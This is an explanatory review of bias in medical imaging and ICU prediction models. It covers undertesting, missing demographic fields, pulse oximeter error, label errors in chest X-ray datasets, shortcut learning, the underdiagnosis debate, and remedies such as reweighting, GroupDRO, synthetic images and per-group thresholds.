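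More careful methods rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. *Predicting in-hospital mortality in ICU patients with lymphoma using machine learning models* used records of 1,591 patients from MIMIC-IV. A statistical test rejected the assumption that values were missing completely at random (p = 0.002). The researchers then assumed that values were missing at random and filled in each one 20 times with plausible values. Using only patients with complete records changed the AUROC by less than 2%, which is reassuring about the average patient, but results for a small group could still have changed. Nor can any test on the recorded data alone exclude that values are missing not at random. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) uses simulated patients to study that problem. Because the true values are known in a simulation, the researchers could measure the error of each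 imputation method in each group, and whether the choice of method widened the gap between groups in the final predictions.

### When untested patients count as healthy

A missing test does more harm when its result is used as the label. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who are ill. Doctors test 80% of the ill people in group A and 40% of those in group B. The test is always right, and the dataset labels everyone without a positive result as healthy.

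| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Really ill | 200 | 200 |
| Ill and tested | 160 | 80 |
| Ill but recorded as healthy | 40 | 120 |
| True rate of illness | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded rate of illness | 16% | 8% |

A model that fits these records perfectly will put the average risk at 16% in group A and 8% in group B, although the true risks are equal. If a hospital offered follow-up to groups with a predicted risk above 10%, it would leave out group B. Testing the model on held-out records would not expose the error, because those records contain it too. Adding patients would make the 8% estimate more precise without correcting it.

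Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out when unequal testing harms a model. The exception is when the groups do not differ in the model's inputs or in how those inputs relate to disease. The model then cannot tell the groups apart and performs equally well, or badly, in both. In the example, it would give everyone a risk of 12%, which is too low by the same amount for both groups. A model without race as an input may still tell the groups apart, because other inputs, such as a postcode, may be correlated with race.

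In the simulations by Chang and colleagues, the effect also depended on which group doctors undertested. When they missed ill people in the lower-risk group, the difference in AUROC between groups never exceeded 0.01, because few of the ill belonged to that group. When they missed ill people in the higher-risk group, the difference grew with the number missed. A difference could also arise if the same symptoms meant different things in the two groups, as with heart attacks in women and men. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients. In the worked example, a model might rank people within group B correctly and still estimate everyone's risk there at half its true value, so checking the AUROC in each group could miss the problem.

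Undertesting can make a model look better for the group it serves worse. Suppose the 80 tested patients in group B are the obvious cases, and the model flags 72 of them but only 12 of the 120 untested cases. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity is 42% (84 of 200). *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines this kind of distortion in University of Michigan records, comparing Black patients with all White patients and with a matched group of White patients.

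Real differences in testing seem to be much smaller than 80% against 40%. In MIMIC-IV, Chang and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely than White patients to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. They noted that this did not prove undertesting, because the patients' needs may have differed. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, which covered emergency departments in Boston (using MIMIC-IV) and Michigan. They paired each Black patient with a White patient who had the same age, sex, complaint and triage urgency score.

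Before matching, 69.6% of White patients in Boston had a blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients. After matching, the figures were much closer, at 63.0% and 61.3%. For blood cultures, which detect serious infections, they were 10.3% and 9.5%. Doctors measured troponin, a marker of heart damage, less often in White patients (17.2%) than in Black patients (19.3%). The Michigan results were similar.

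Matching on the urgency score could hide bias if nurses score Black patients as less urgent, but the results were similar without matching on the score. However, the matched sample included only about half of the Black patients' visits in Boston. The study also can't measure the share of ill people in each group who went untested, which is the figure that matters, because nobody knows which untested patients were ill. If the difference in blood culture testing were just as large among infected patients, a model would understate Black patients' relative risk by roughly 8%. That error would be hard to notice but is worth correcting.

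*Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* found that Black and Hispanic patients in MIMIC-III had significantly fewer vital-sign measurements than White patients in their first 24 hours of intensive care, even after adjusting for their health on arrival. With fewer measurements, staff and models have fewer chances to detect that a patient is getting worse.

### Missing age, sex and race

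Researchers could find these differences only because the records included race. Even a serious bias can't be detected from a dataset that has no field for race, sex or age. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) compared models' errors by age and sex in CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest but had to leave out MIMIC-CXR, whose files lacked both. Users who also have access to MIMIC-IV can recover age and sex by matching patient numbers, but only because the same team released both databases. Most image collections have no second database to match against.

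A partly filled field can also mislead. Suppose 100 Black patients have a disease and a model detects it in 70 of them. Race is blank for 40 of the 100, who arrived in a rush and had poorer images, and the model detects the disease in only 20 of those. Among the 60 with a recorded race, it detects the disease in 50, so its sensitivity for Black patients appears to be 83% when it is 70%. Categories also vary between hospitals. The Boston hospital records "Hispanic/Latino" as a race, but the Michigan hospital does not use that category. Chang and colleagues had to leave Hispanic patients out of the Boston data because the records do not show which of them are also Black or White.

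### A measurement that is wrong for some patients

A recorded value can be wrong. Pulse oximeters shine red and infrared light through the finger and use the light that gets through to calculate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and on average the devices read too high on darker skin.

Open intensive-care data can reveal errors in pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, because the records often include a more accurate measurement from arterial blood. Michael Sjoding and his colleagues compared the two in a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, partly using data from eICU, which covers intensive-care units across the US. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, a range that doctors usually find acceptable, the arterial sample showed less than 88% in about 17% of readings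 from Black patients and 6% of those from White patients. The comparison covers only patients sick enough to need arterial samples, and it uses race as a rough substitute for skin tone, which these databases do not record.

A model trained on pulse oximeter readings will tend to underestimate how ill patients with darker skin are. A label such as "oxygen below 88%" will miss some of these patients if it is based on the oximeter. The error can also create missing values. If doctors order an arterial sample when the oximeter shows a low reading, they will order fewer for patients whose readings are falsely high, who most need the accurate measurement. Recruiting more patients with darker skin would not remove the error, since the oximeter would misread them in the same way.

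### Labels that software took from reports

Software that takes labels from radiology reports can mark a disease as present when the radiologist only mentioned it. Rafferty and Rajan describe a patient with a history of lymphoma and a fever, whose doctor requested an X-ray to look for pneumonia. The radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the software labelled the image with both pneumonia and lung cancer.

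To estimate how common such errors are, Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists said whether they agreed with each image's label and, if not, what they would put instead.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR: agreement of radiologists 1 and 2 | CheXpert: agreement of radiologists 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
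| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lung | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Overall, the radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and with about half of those in CheXpert. These percentages don't apply to the full datasets, because the sample had equal numbers of each label, while "no finding", which is usually right, is much more common than the others. Weighting the MIMIC-CXR results by how often each label occurs in the images that Rafferty and Rajan used to train models raises average agreement from about 55% to 71%. Each percentage is also very rough, because the sample had 20 images per label.

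Some of the disagreement has other causes. The researchers renamed the original "lung lesion" label "lung cancer" on a radiologist's advice, but a lesion is not always cancer. For around 20% of images, the two radiologists also disagreed with each other about whether the label was right. A small pneumothorax is hard to see on a frontal X-ray, and whoever wrote the report may have had a side view or earlier images.

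But the reports suggest that the software was often at fault. For CheXpert, the researchers read the reports for the 70 images on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label. The report supported the radiologist in 64 cases, the label in five and neither in one. For MIMIC-CXR, the report supported the radiologist in 61 cases and the label in eight, although the paper gives a total of 71 images and its categories add up to 74.

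If a test set contains the same errors as the training set, a model that reproduces them is scored as correct. The study did not examine whether label errors were more common in some groups of patients, but there are reasons to expect that they were. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, point out that a report on a follow-up scan may not repeat what doctors already know, so software can label a long-standing condition as absent. That error would mostly affect people with chronic illnesses. Other labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing, such as health spending used as a proxy for illness.

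Better labels are possible but take more work. For VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese collection, three radiologists independently labelled each of 15,000 training images, and five agreed on labels for each of 3,000 test images. The collection is still only a small fraction of the size of MIMIC-CXR. Language models can reduce the work. Matsuo and colleagues describe CheX-GPT, which learned to label reports from examples that GPT-4 had labelled. Researchers can apply such tools to old datasets only if they have the reports, which MIMIC-CXR includes. ChestX-ray14 has fewer restrictions on access but is harder to check, because it lacks the reports and anyone who wants to correct its labels has to look at the images again.

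### Shortcuts

Even when the labels are correct, a model can learn a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't a sign of the disease. The best-known example concerns pneumothorax, which doctors often treat by putting a drain in the chest. In public datasets, many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show patients who already have the drain. If 80 out of 100 do, a model that detects only drains would have a sensitivity of 80%. It would be useless for a patient who has just arrived with chest pain and has no drain yet, so it would fail most often for people who wait longest for treatment.

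Skin images have a similar problem. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin next to a mole that worries them, so a model can learn to associate ink with melanoma. It may then flag a harmless mole that is marked or miss a melanoma that isn't. Drains and skin markings were already familiar problems by 2022, when Varoquaux and Cheplygina included both in their review of the field's failures. Other cues include breathing tubes in MIMIC-CXR, which indicate that a patient is very ill, and pacemakers in CheXpert, which indicate chronic heart disease.

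Images can also reveal which hospital they came from, through the scanner, the processing software or the letters that technicians place at the edge to mark left and right. If one hospital treats more pneumonia than another, a model trained on images from both can improve its predictions by recognising the hospital. In the images that Rafferty and Rajan used, about 9% of those from MIMIC-CXR and 2.6% of those from PadChest had the pneumonia label. In a combined training set, an image from MIMIC-CXR would therefore be more than three times as likely to have that label as one from PadChest.

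The COVID-19 datasets of 2020 were an extreme case of misleading cues. Hospitals had few images of the new disease to share, so people combined COVID-19 cases from one source with healthy cases from another. Matsuo and colleagues cite a systematic review that found many of these poorly documented "remix" datasets. A model trained on such a dataset can separate the ill from the healthy by recognising the source instead of the disease. If, for example, the ill are adults and the healthy are children from a paediatric collection, a model could get a nearly perfect score by judging the size of the chest. It would score just as well on held-back images from the same collection, but might do no better than chance in a hospital where ill and healthy patients go through the same scanner.

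Papers from that period often reported accuracy above 99%, but Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a review of 62 studies that found none with potential for clinical use. Mixed sources were one reason for the high accuracy. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, suggest another reason, that some teams had put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. This can also happen when a dataset contains copies of images from another dataset.

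### Can a model tell which dataset an image came from?

Dack and Dai trained models to identify which dataset a chest X-ray came from. They used 100,000 frontal images from each of four of the best-known datasets, ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, and converted them all to the same file format and size. No patient appeared in both the training and the test set. They then removed more and more of the image. In one version, they cropped it tightly around the lungs and covered the top corners, where most of the lettering is. In another, they kept only the tissue of the heart, lungs and nearby vessels. They also tried flat maps of where each organ lies, and thin outlines of the organs on a black background.

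The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a dataset's images that the model identifies correctly with the share of its predictions for that dataset that are correct. Random guessing would score about 25.

| What the model saw | AlexNet (2012) | ResNet50 (2015) | Vision transformer (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped image, corners covered | 97.8 | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 95.5 | 99.0 | 91.6 |
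| Map of the organs | 85.5 | 86.6 | 68.4 |
| Outlines of the organs | 86.3 | 88.6 | 61.3 |

An image's origin can therefore be recognised from the tissue even when the lettering is covered, probably because each hospital's equipment and software leave their own pattern of brightness and texture. The researchers had also obtained the images by different routes. They downloaded PadChest, the easiest to recognise, in a version someone else had already converted.

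The result for outlines is harder to interpret. An outline has no texture, so the model must be using shape, and shape depends on who the patients are. In the images that Rafferty and Rajan used, 63% of PadChest patients were over 65, compared with 12% in ChestX-ray14, and about two-thirds of CheXpert patients were men. The models may therefore have partly recognised age and sex. The outlines also came from another model, which may make different mistakes on each dataset.

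Rafferty and Rajan ran a similar experiment without covering anything and got an F1 score of 99.3. Both experiments show that the images contain signatures a model can detect, but neither shows that a model trained to detect disease uses them. Using them can improve a model's predictions when the source helps predict the label, as in a dataset that mixes hospitals with different rates of disease. When all the images come from one hospital, its signature is the same in every image and doesn't help predict the label, although drains and other cues that differ between patients still can.

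Tests on outside data give an idea of the possible damage. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of model on each of the four datasets and tested them on the other three. One type, DenseNet161, had an AUROC of 0.88 on MIMIC-CXR when trained there, but between 0.48 and 0.50 on the other datasets, which is no better than guessing. When decision thresholds were carried over unchanged, many models flagged almost everyone. These results probably overstate the effect of shortcuts. Among models trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, the AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 depending on the type of model, and this variation suggests that technical differences in how the images were prepared also contributed. The datasets also define some labels differently, so a prediction can be scored as wrong only because the definitions differ.

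### Rating datasets from their documentation

Reading a dataset's documentation to judge how likely it is to cause bias is quicker than running experiments like these. Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025) did this for public collections of abdominal scans in *State of Abdominal CT Datasets*. They found 46 datasets with 50,256 scans, of which only 20,559 were unique. A doctor with experience in machine learning rated each dataset with at least 100 cases as low, medium or high risk for eight kinds of bias, including a narrow range of diseases, a poor mix of ethnic groups, inconsistent labels and differences in scanning methods.

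The review then rated a dataset's overall bias "critical" if five or more of its eight ratings were high, and "high" if three or four were. Three medium ratings counted as one high rating, as did two items that the documentation didn't cover. By this method, 63% of the datasets had a high risk of performing differently elsewhere, 57% had a high risk from how their patients were selected, and 47% had at least three high ratings.

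These percentages reflect one person's judgment of the datasets' documentation. For the review, no one rated the datasets a second time to check whether the ratings matched, or trained models to test whether the ratings predicted errors. Counting missing information as risk encourages better documentation, but it doesn't distinguish a poorly documented dataset from a biased one. For example, a pancreatic cancer dataset had two high ratings, two medium ratings and four blanks. The blanks alone raise its total from two to four and its overall rating from medium to high.

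The review is also inconsistent. It says it rated 19 datasets, but its table lists 17. Under its own rules, a trauma dataset with five low ratings should have a low overall risk, but the review lists it as moderate. AbdomenAtlas is listed as low overall, although its three low ratings are too few under those rules. The individual ratings are more useful than the overall ones because a reader can compare each with the dataset's documentation.

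Inconsistent labelling was the least common problem in the review, with only about 5% of datasets at high risk. That figure may be correct, because experts drew or checked most of the organ outlines in these collections. But documentation can only describe how people made the labels. The errors in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR were found when radiologists looked at the images and researchers went back to the reports.

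## Why models make more errors for some groups, and what reduces the gap

A model may miss more illness in one group because it is worse at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones in that group. Or it may distinguish them equally well in both groups but give one group higher scores overall, so a single decision threshold produces different errors in each. A hospital can correct the difference in scores by adjusting the threshold for one group, but only a better model can fix a poor ability to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

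### Ranking and thresholds

Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, and the hospital flags everyone who scores 1 or more.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without the finding | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average score with the finding | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| FPR at a threshold of 1 | 16% | 31% | 16% |
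| Sensitivity at a threshold of 1 | 84% | 93% | 50% |

Scores in group B are 0.5 higher than in group A. This doesn't change the order of patients within the group, so the AUROC is the same for both groups. But the model gives false alarms to 31% of healthy people in group B and 16% in group A, and it misses 7% of ill people in group B and 16% in group A. Which group is worse off depends on whether a false alarm or a missed illness does more harm. If the hospital raised group B's threshold from 1 to 1.5, the two groups would have the same error rates.

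No threshold does this for group C. Lowering its threshold to 0 would raise sensitivity to 84%, but would also give half of the group's healthy people a false alarm.

Scores can shift even when a model works as intended. Suppose that 20% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have the disease, and that the model can estimate age from the image. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease given the image = odds of disease in the group × likelihood ratio of the image

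where the likelihood ratio is how much more common such an image is among the ill than among the healthy. The odds are 0.25 for the older group and 0.11 for the younger, so when two images show the same signs, the older patient's odds are 2.25 times as high. A model that estimates these odds correctly will, with one threshold, flag more of the older patients, both ill and healthy.

### The underdiagnosis debate

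Much of the argument about bias in chest X-ray models goes back to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three (707,626 images). They then examined the "no finding" label, which means that an image shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the model labels healthy, so a high false positive rate (FPR) means the model misses many ill patients. Each model used one threshold for all patients.

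In MIMIC-CXR, the model missed illness more often in patients who were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. The rate of missed illness was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. Results for CheXpert were similar for sex and age, the only characteristics available. In ChestX-ray14, the model missed illness most often in men and in people over 80. That dataset comes from a research hospital that admits patients only if its scientists are studying their illness, and it has few images of people over 80.

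Groups whose illnesses were missed more often had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random noise would have increased both kinds of error, so the models must be selectively labelling under-served patients as healthy. They suspected that doctors had underdiagnosed these patients and that the models amplified the error. But a shift in scores, as between groups A and B above, would produce the same pattern even if doctors had not underdiagnosed these patients.

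In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the study could not establish the cause. The groups differed in age and in how often they were ill. In CheXpert, for example, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of women under 40. Bernhardt and colleagues expected any model with a single threshold to make different errors in groups that differ this much.

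Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the labels. If doctors wrongly recorded 20 of 100 ill women as healthy, a model that copied the doctors would look perfect when tested on these records, although it missed 20 women, while a model that detected all 100 would appear to make 20 errors. Because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each dataset at random into training and test sets, any such errors were in both. The measured gap could therefore be smaller or larger than the real one. The software that produced CheXpert's labels was also unreliable for "no finding", with an F1 score of only 0.76 against radiologists' labels. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that this experiment could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data, but they did not suggest that the models were fair.

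Glocker, Jones and colleagues (*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, 2021) tried to separate the two by resampling the test set. They set each model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% across all patients and measured errors by race. They then repeatedly drew images from the test set to build a new one in which the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and rates of disease.

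| | Original test set: White, Black | Resampled test set: White, Black |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert: FPR | 20%, 23% | 20%, 20% |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR: FPR | 19%, 25% | 20%, 21% |
| Fluid around the lung, CheXpert: sensitivity | 77%, 71% | 78%, 72% |
| Fluid around the lung, MIMIC-CXR: sensitivity | 84%, 79% | 85%, 80% |

For "no finding", the gap almost disappeared. Black patients were on average several years younger than White patients in both datasets, and those who were ill had a different mix of diseases. In MIMIC-CXR, fluid around the lung appeared in 16% of Black patients' images and 27% of White patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that models missed patients with fluid less often than ill patients in general, and patients with lung lesions more often. A model will miss a larger share of the ill patients in a group with fewer easy cases, even if it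 treats identical images the same way.

After resampling, the model still missed fluid around the lung more often in Black patients than in White patients. In CheXpert, it was also slightly worse at distinguishing Black patients with fluid from those without it (AUROC 0.85, against 0.87 for White patients). In MIMIC-CXR, it was slightly better at this for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89) but still missed fluid more often in them because their scores were lower overall.

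A gap that resampling explains can still harm patients. A hospital can't resample its patients, and an ill 25-year-old whom the model classifies as healthy may go untreated whatever the statistical reason. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already written that a lower rate of disease in a group would not excuse missing more of its ill patients. But the cause of the gap does affect the choice of remedy. Different thresholds or weights can compensate for differences in age and disease rates. If doctors recorded ill patients as healthy, Bernhardt and colleagues see little alternative to labelling the images again.

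### The same question across 133 models

Glocker and colleagues tested only a few models and two labels. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same pattern held more widely. They took 13 publicly available encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for each task. This gave 133 models, of which 117 were for 13 findings on chest X-rays, eight for skin cancer and eight for glaucoma. The researchers used 702,206 images from ten public datasets. They set a single threshold for each model to give 80% sensitivity on separate validation images.

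For each model, the researchers subtracted the lowest group's result from the highest group's. This difference is almost always above zero, even for a model that treats every group equally, because some group will score highest by chance. To find out how large a difference chance would produce, they drew random samples of patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together. This matters because a model tends to make the same error on several images of one patient. When the researchers shuffled race among patients at random, a test that treated every image as independent found a "significant" difference in false positive rate 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% for the test that resampled patients. Earlier studies that treated images as independent may therefore have overstated how certain their gaps were.

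Among the chest X-ray datasets, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, and each comes from a single hospital. The researchers tested the 117 chest X-ray models on each dataset.

| Difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUROC (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
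| Models with a significant difference in FPR | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in FPR (expected by chance) | 12 points (4) | 6 points (3) |

In the typical model, one racial group in the Boston hospital had 12 more false alarms than another per 100 images without the finding in question. The results changed when the researchers pooled all the hospitals, and the AUROC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 models. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals looked like a difference between races.

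The group with the fewest false alarms often had the most missed findings, as expected if the models' scores were shifted lower for that group. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the models gave false alarms for a median of 13 in 100 healthy images of Hispanic patients and 28 in 100 of White patients. They detected 50 in 100 findings in the Hispanic patients and 70 in 100 in the White patients. The evidence on missed findings is weaker than the evidence on false alarms. No racial difference in sensitivity was statistically significant within either hospital, partly because far fewer images have a given finding than lack it.

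For age, however, the AUROC within hospitals differed significantly between groups in 64 of the 117 models. These models were worse at ranking patients in some age groups, which moving thresholds would not fix. Differences in AUROC between patients with different insurance disappeared when the researchers compared people of similar age. For sex, they found significant differences in AUROC only in PadChest, in eight of 54 models, seven of which were for detecting an enlarged heart.

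Lotfinia and colleagues also reanalysed nine published studies that gave enough detail. At most one of 34 differences in AUROC was significant, compared with 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or FPR. Newer models trained on both images and text show a similar trade-off. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model's FPR for "no finding" differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR. It also reports that groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms.

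A difference in AUROC that is not significant may still be real, and the tests could reliably detect only large ones. In MIMIC-CXR, a typical model would have needed a difference of about 0.08 to reach significance, even before the correction for testing many models. When researchers checked the test's power by adding noise to the smallest group's scores, it detected a median difference of 0.078 64% of the time and a difference of 0.042 only 25% of the time. The main tests were probably less sensitive than this, because they used a stricter standard for significance. In CheXpert, the typical difference was almost exactly what chance would produce, which is more reassuring than the lack of significance alone. In MIMIC-CXR it was somewhat larger, so some models may rank one racial group less well.

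The evidence on skin is even weaker. No difference by skin type was significant, but only 689 of the test images showed the two darkest types. Data from two American hospitals also cannot represent the rest of the world.

### Does the make-up of the training data matter?

Lotfinia and colleagues also trained 22 encoders, some on all 180,300 training images from MIMIC-CXR and some on a smaller set with 5,576 images from each of five racial categories. Balancing the data did not reduce the racial gap in false positive rate. The median gap within hospitals was 9.6 points with balanced data and 8.9 with the original mix. It was 9.3 points even with an untrained encoder with random weights.

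Balanced data may still help despite this result. The researchers balanced only the data for the encoder, then trained every final classifier on the same unbalanced images. The classifier turns the encoder's output into a score, so it could have reintroduced a shift. The balanced set was also less than a sixth the size of the full one.

An earlier experiment varied the share of images from women in the training data for the whole model and found a clear effect. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models on ChestX-ray14 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images from women. They kept the total at 48,568 images and gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease, so that only the mix of sexes changed. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and found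 the same pattern in CheXpert and with two other types of network.

Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women, and vice versa. When one sex supplied a quarter of the images, the average AUROC for that sex was still significantly lower than with an even split. Models trained on an even split did about as well for each sex as models trained only on that sex, so replacing half of a group's images with images of another group apparently did little to reduce performance for the first group.

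These results are compatible with those of Lotfinia and colleagues. Women supply 41% of the CheXpert images that Glocker and colleagues used and 47% of those from MIMIC-CXR, so both datasets are much more balanced than those that did harm in Larrazabal's experiment. The results for race are harder to reconcile, because only 7% of the CheXpert images are of Black patients. Racial groups may differ less than the sexes in the features that a model needs to recognise disease, or the tests may have been too weak to detect the loss in performance. The make-up of the data probably matters most when a group is nearly absent and its anatomy differs, as when models trained on adults classified infants' healthy hearts as enlarged.

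Training a model only on data from the group it serves worst may not close the gap. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) found that some models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men. Cropping the breasts out of the images did not reduce the gap, although researchers had suspected that breast shadows hid disease. The sex with worse results also varied between datasets, even for the same disease, whereas a biological cause should put the same sex at a disadvantage in every dataset. The study suggests that label errors, image quality and other features of each dataset were responsible, and more images of women from the same source would have the same flaws.

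### Rebalancing and reweighting

The most direct correction is to collect more data from the group that a model serves badly. It is also the slowest, and it works only if the new labels are accurate. If collecting more data is impossible, developers can show the model existing images from the small group more often, or give each of them more weight in training. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. Weighted training minimises

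L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ, with wᵢ = N / (K × n)

where ℓᵢ is the error on image i, N the number of images, K the number of groups and n the number of images in the group that image i belongs to. The CheXpert training set of Glocker and colleagues had 59,238 images of White patients, 11,371 of Asian patients and 5,596 of Black patients. The weights would be 0.43, 2.23 and 4.54, so that each group counts for a third of the total.

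These weights equalise the groups' influence but leave a link between group and disease. In MIMIC-CXR, 40% of Black patients' training images had the label "no finding", compared with 31% overall, so a model could still gain by treating signs of race as signs of health. To remove the link, developers can weight each combination of group g and label y by

w(g, y) = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y)

which is the share that the combination would have if race and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Black patients' images with "no finding" would get a weight of 0.78 and their other images 1.15.

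Reweighting adds no information. The 5,596 images of Black patients in CheXpert came from 1,751 people, and a model that gives them ten times the weight of White patients' images may learn features peculiar to those people. For estimating a simple average, the weighted dataset would be only as informative as about 32,000 equally weighted images, or 42% of its actual size. If doctors missed diagnoses in one group, reweighting may also give those errors more influence.

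More elaborate methods adjust each group's weight during training or are designed to make the model ignore the patient's group. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) repeatedly shifts weight towards the group with the largest current error. Adversarial training adds a second network, trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and penalises the first network when those predictions are correct.

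Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared these methods with ordinary training in 3,456 models built on MIMIC-CXR. The models predicted four labels, and the comparison covered groups defined by age, sex, race, and sex and race together. In an ordinary model for enlarged hearts, the share of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close that gap while keeping a similar AUROC. Simple resampling narrowed gaps in some cases. Developers can therefore often remove a gap in error rates with little loss of AUROC when patients come from the hospital that supplied the training data.

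The case for adversarial training depends on whether models use the information they encode about a patient's group. Yang and colleagues found that the more accurately they could recover age, race or sex from a model's features, the larger the model's error gap between groups tended to be, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the cases they highlight. This suggests that models use the information, but Glocker and colleagues had shown that information can be recoverable without being used. They could predict race from X-rays about as well with the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs (an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79) as with those of a model for chest disease. The first network was not trained to diagnose disease, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. Removing all information about a characteristic can also do harm when the characteristic affects the disease,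 as sex does with breast cancer.

### Synthetic images

Developers can also generate images of patients from groups that are scarce in the data. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe ChexGen, a model that generates chest X-rays from written descriptions, which can specify the patient's age, sex and race as well as the disease. They trained it on about 960,000 images and descriptions from eight public datasets. ChexGen starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the description.

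Ji and colleagues trained a disease classifier on MIMIC-CXR, then trained it again after adding enough synthetic images to make each smaller group as large as the largest. They compared the two versions' F1 scores.

| Groups compared by | Worst group's F1 score, before and after | Gap between best and worst, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.338, 0.387 | 2.5 points, 1.6 points |
| Race | 0.321, 0.394 | 2.9 points, 1.2 points |
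| Age | 0.363, 0.419 | 2.3 points, 1.2 points |

The worst-off groups gained more than the gaps shrank, so the better-off groups must have improved too. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having more training images rather than from balancing the groups. In another experiment by Ji and colleagues, adding synthetic images based on ordinary reports, without balancing groups, raised the average AUROC from 0.780 to 0.801. The original gaps were also small, at under three points, so the reported reduction of "up to 60%" amounts to 1.7 points.

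ChexGen, an image generator, was trained on the same public datasets whose gaps it is supposed to fill. If those datasets have few images of a disease in one group, ChexGen may give that group's images the disease's textbook appearance and miss any real difference in how it looks in those patients. Two radiologists disagreed widely about how well 150 images matched their descriptions, with average ratings of 1.41 and 0.49 on a scale from −2 to 2. Synthetic images are cheap and avoid some privacy problems, but only tests on real patients from the underrepresented group can show whether they helped.

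### A separate threshold for each group

When the gap comes from a shift in scores, the simplest correction is to give each group its own threshold, as with group B. This requires a sample of patients from each group with reliable diagnoses, but no retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that developers examine thresholds before retraining a model, but didn't test whether this works. They cite a study in which William Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis without using race, by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. Which view is taken often depends on whether the patient can stand.

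Separate thresholds for each group have practical problems, many of which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues set out in 2021. The hospital must know which group each patient belongs to, but people describe their race differently depending on their age, circumstances and surroundings, and some belong to several groups. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and three types of insurance make 120 combinations, each needing its own threshold, and many will have few patients. If developers use 20 ill patients to choose a threshold that gives 80% sensitivity, its true sensitivity could easily be from about 60% to 95%. With 500, the uncertainty falls to about 3.5 percentage points either side of 80%.

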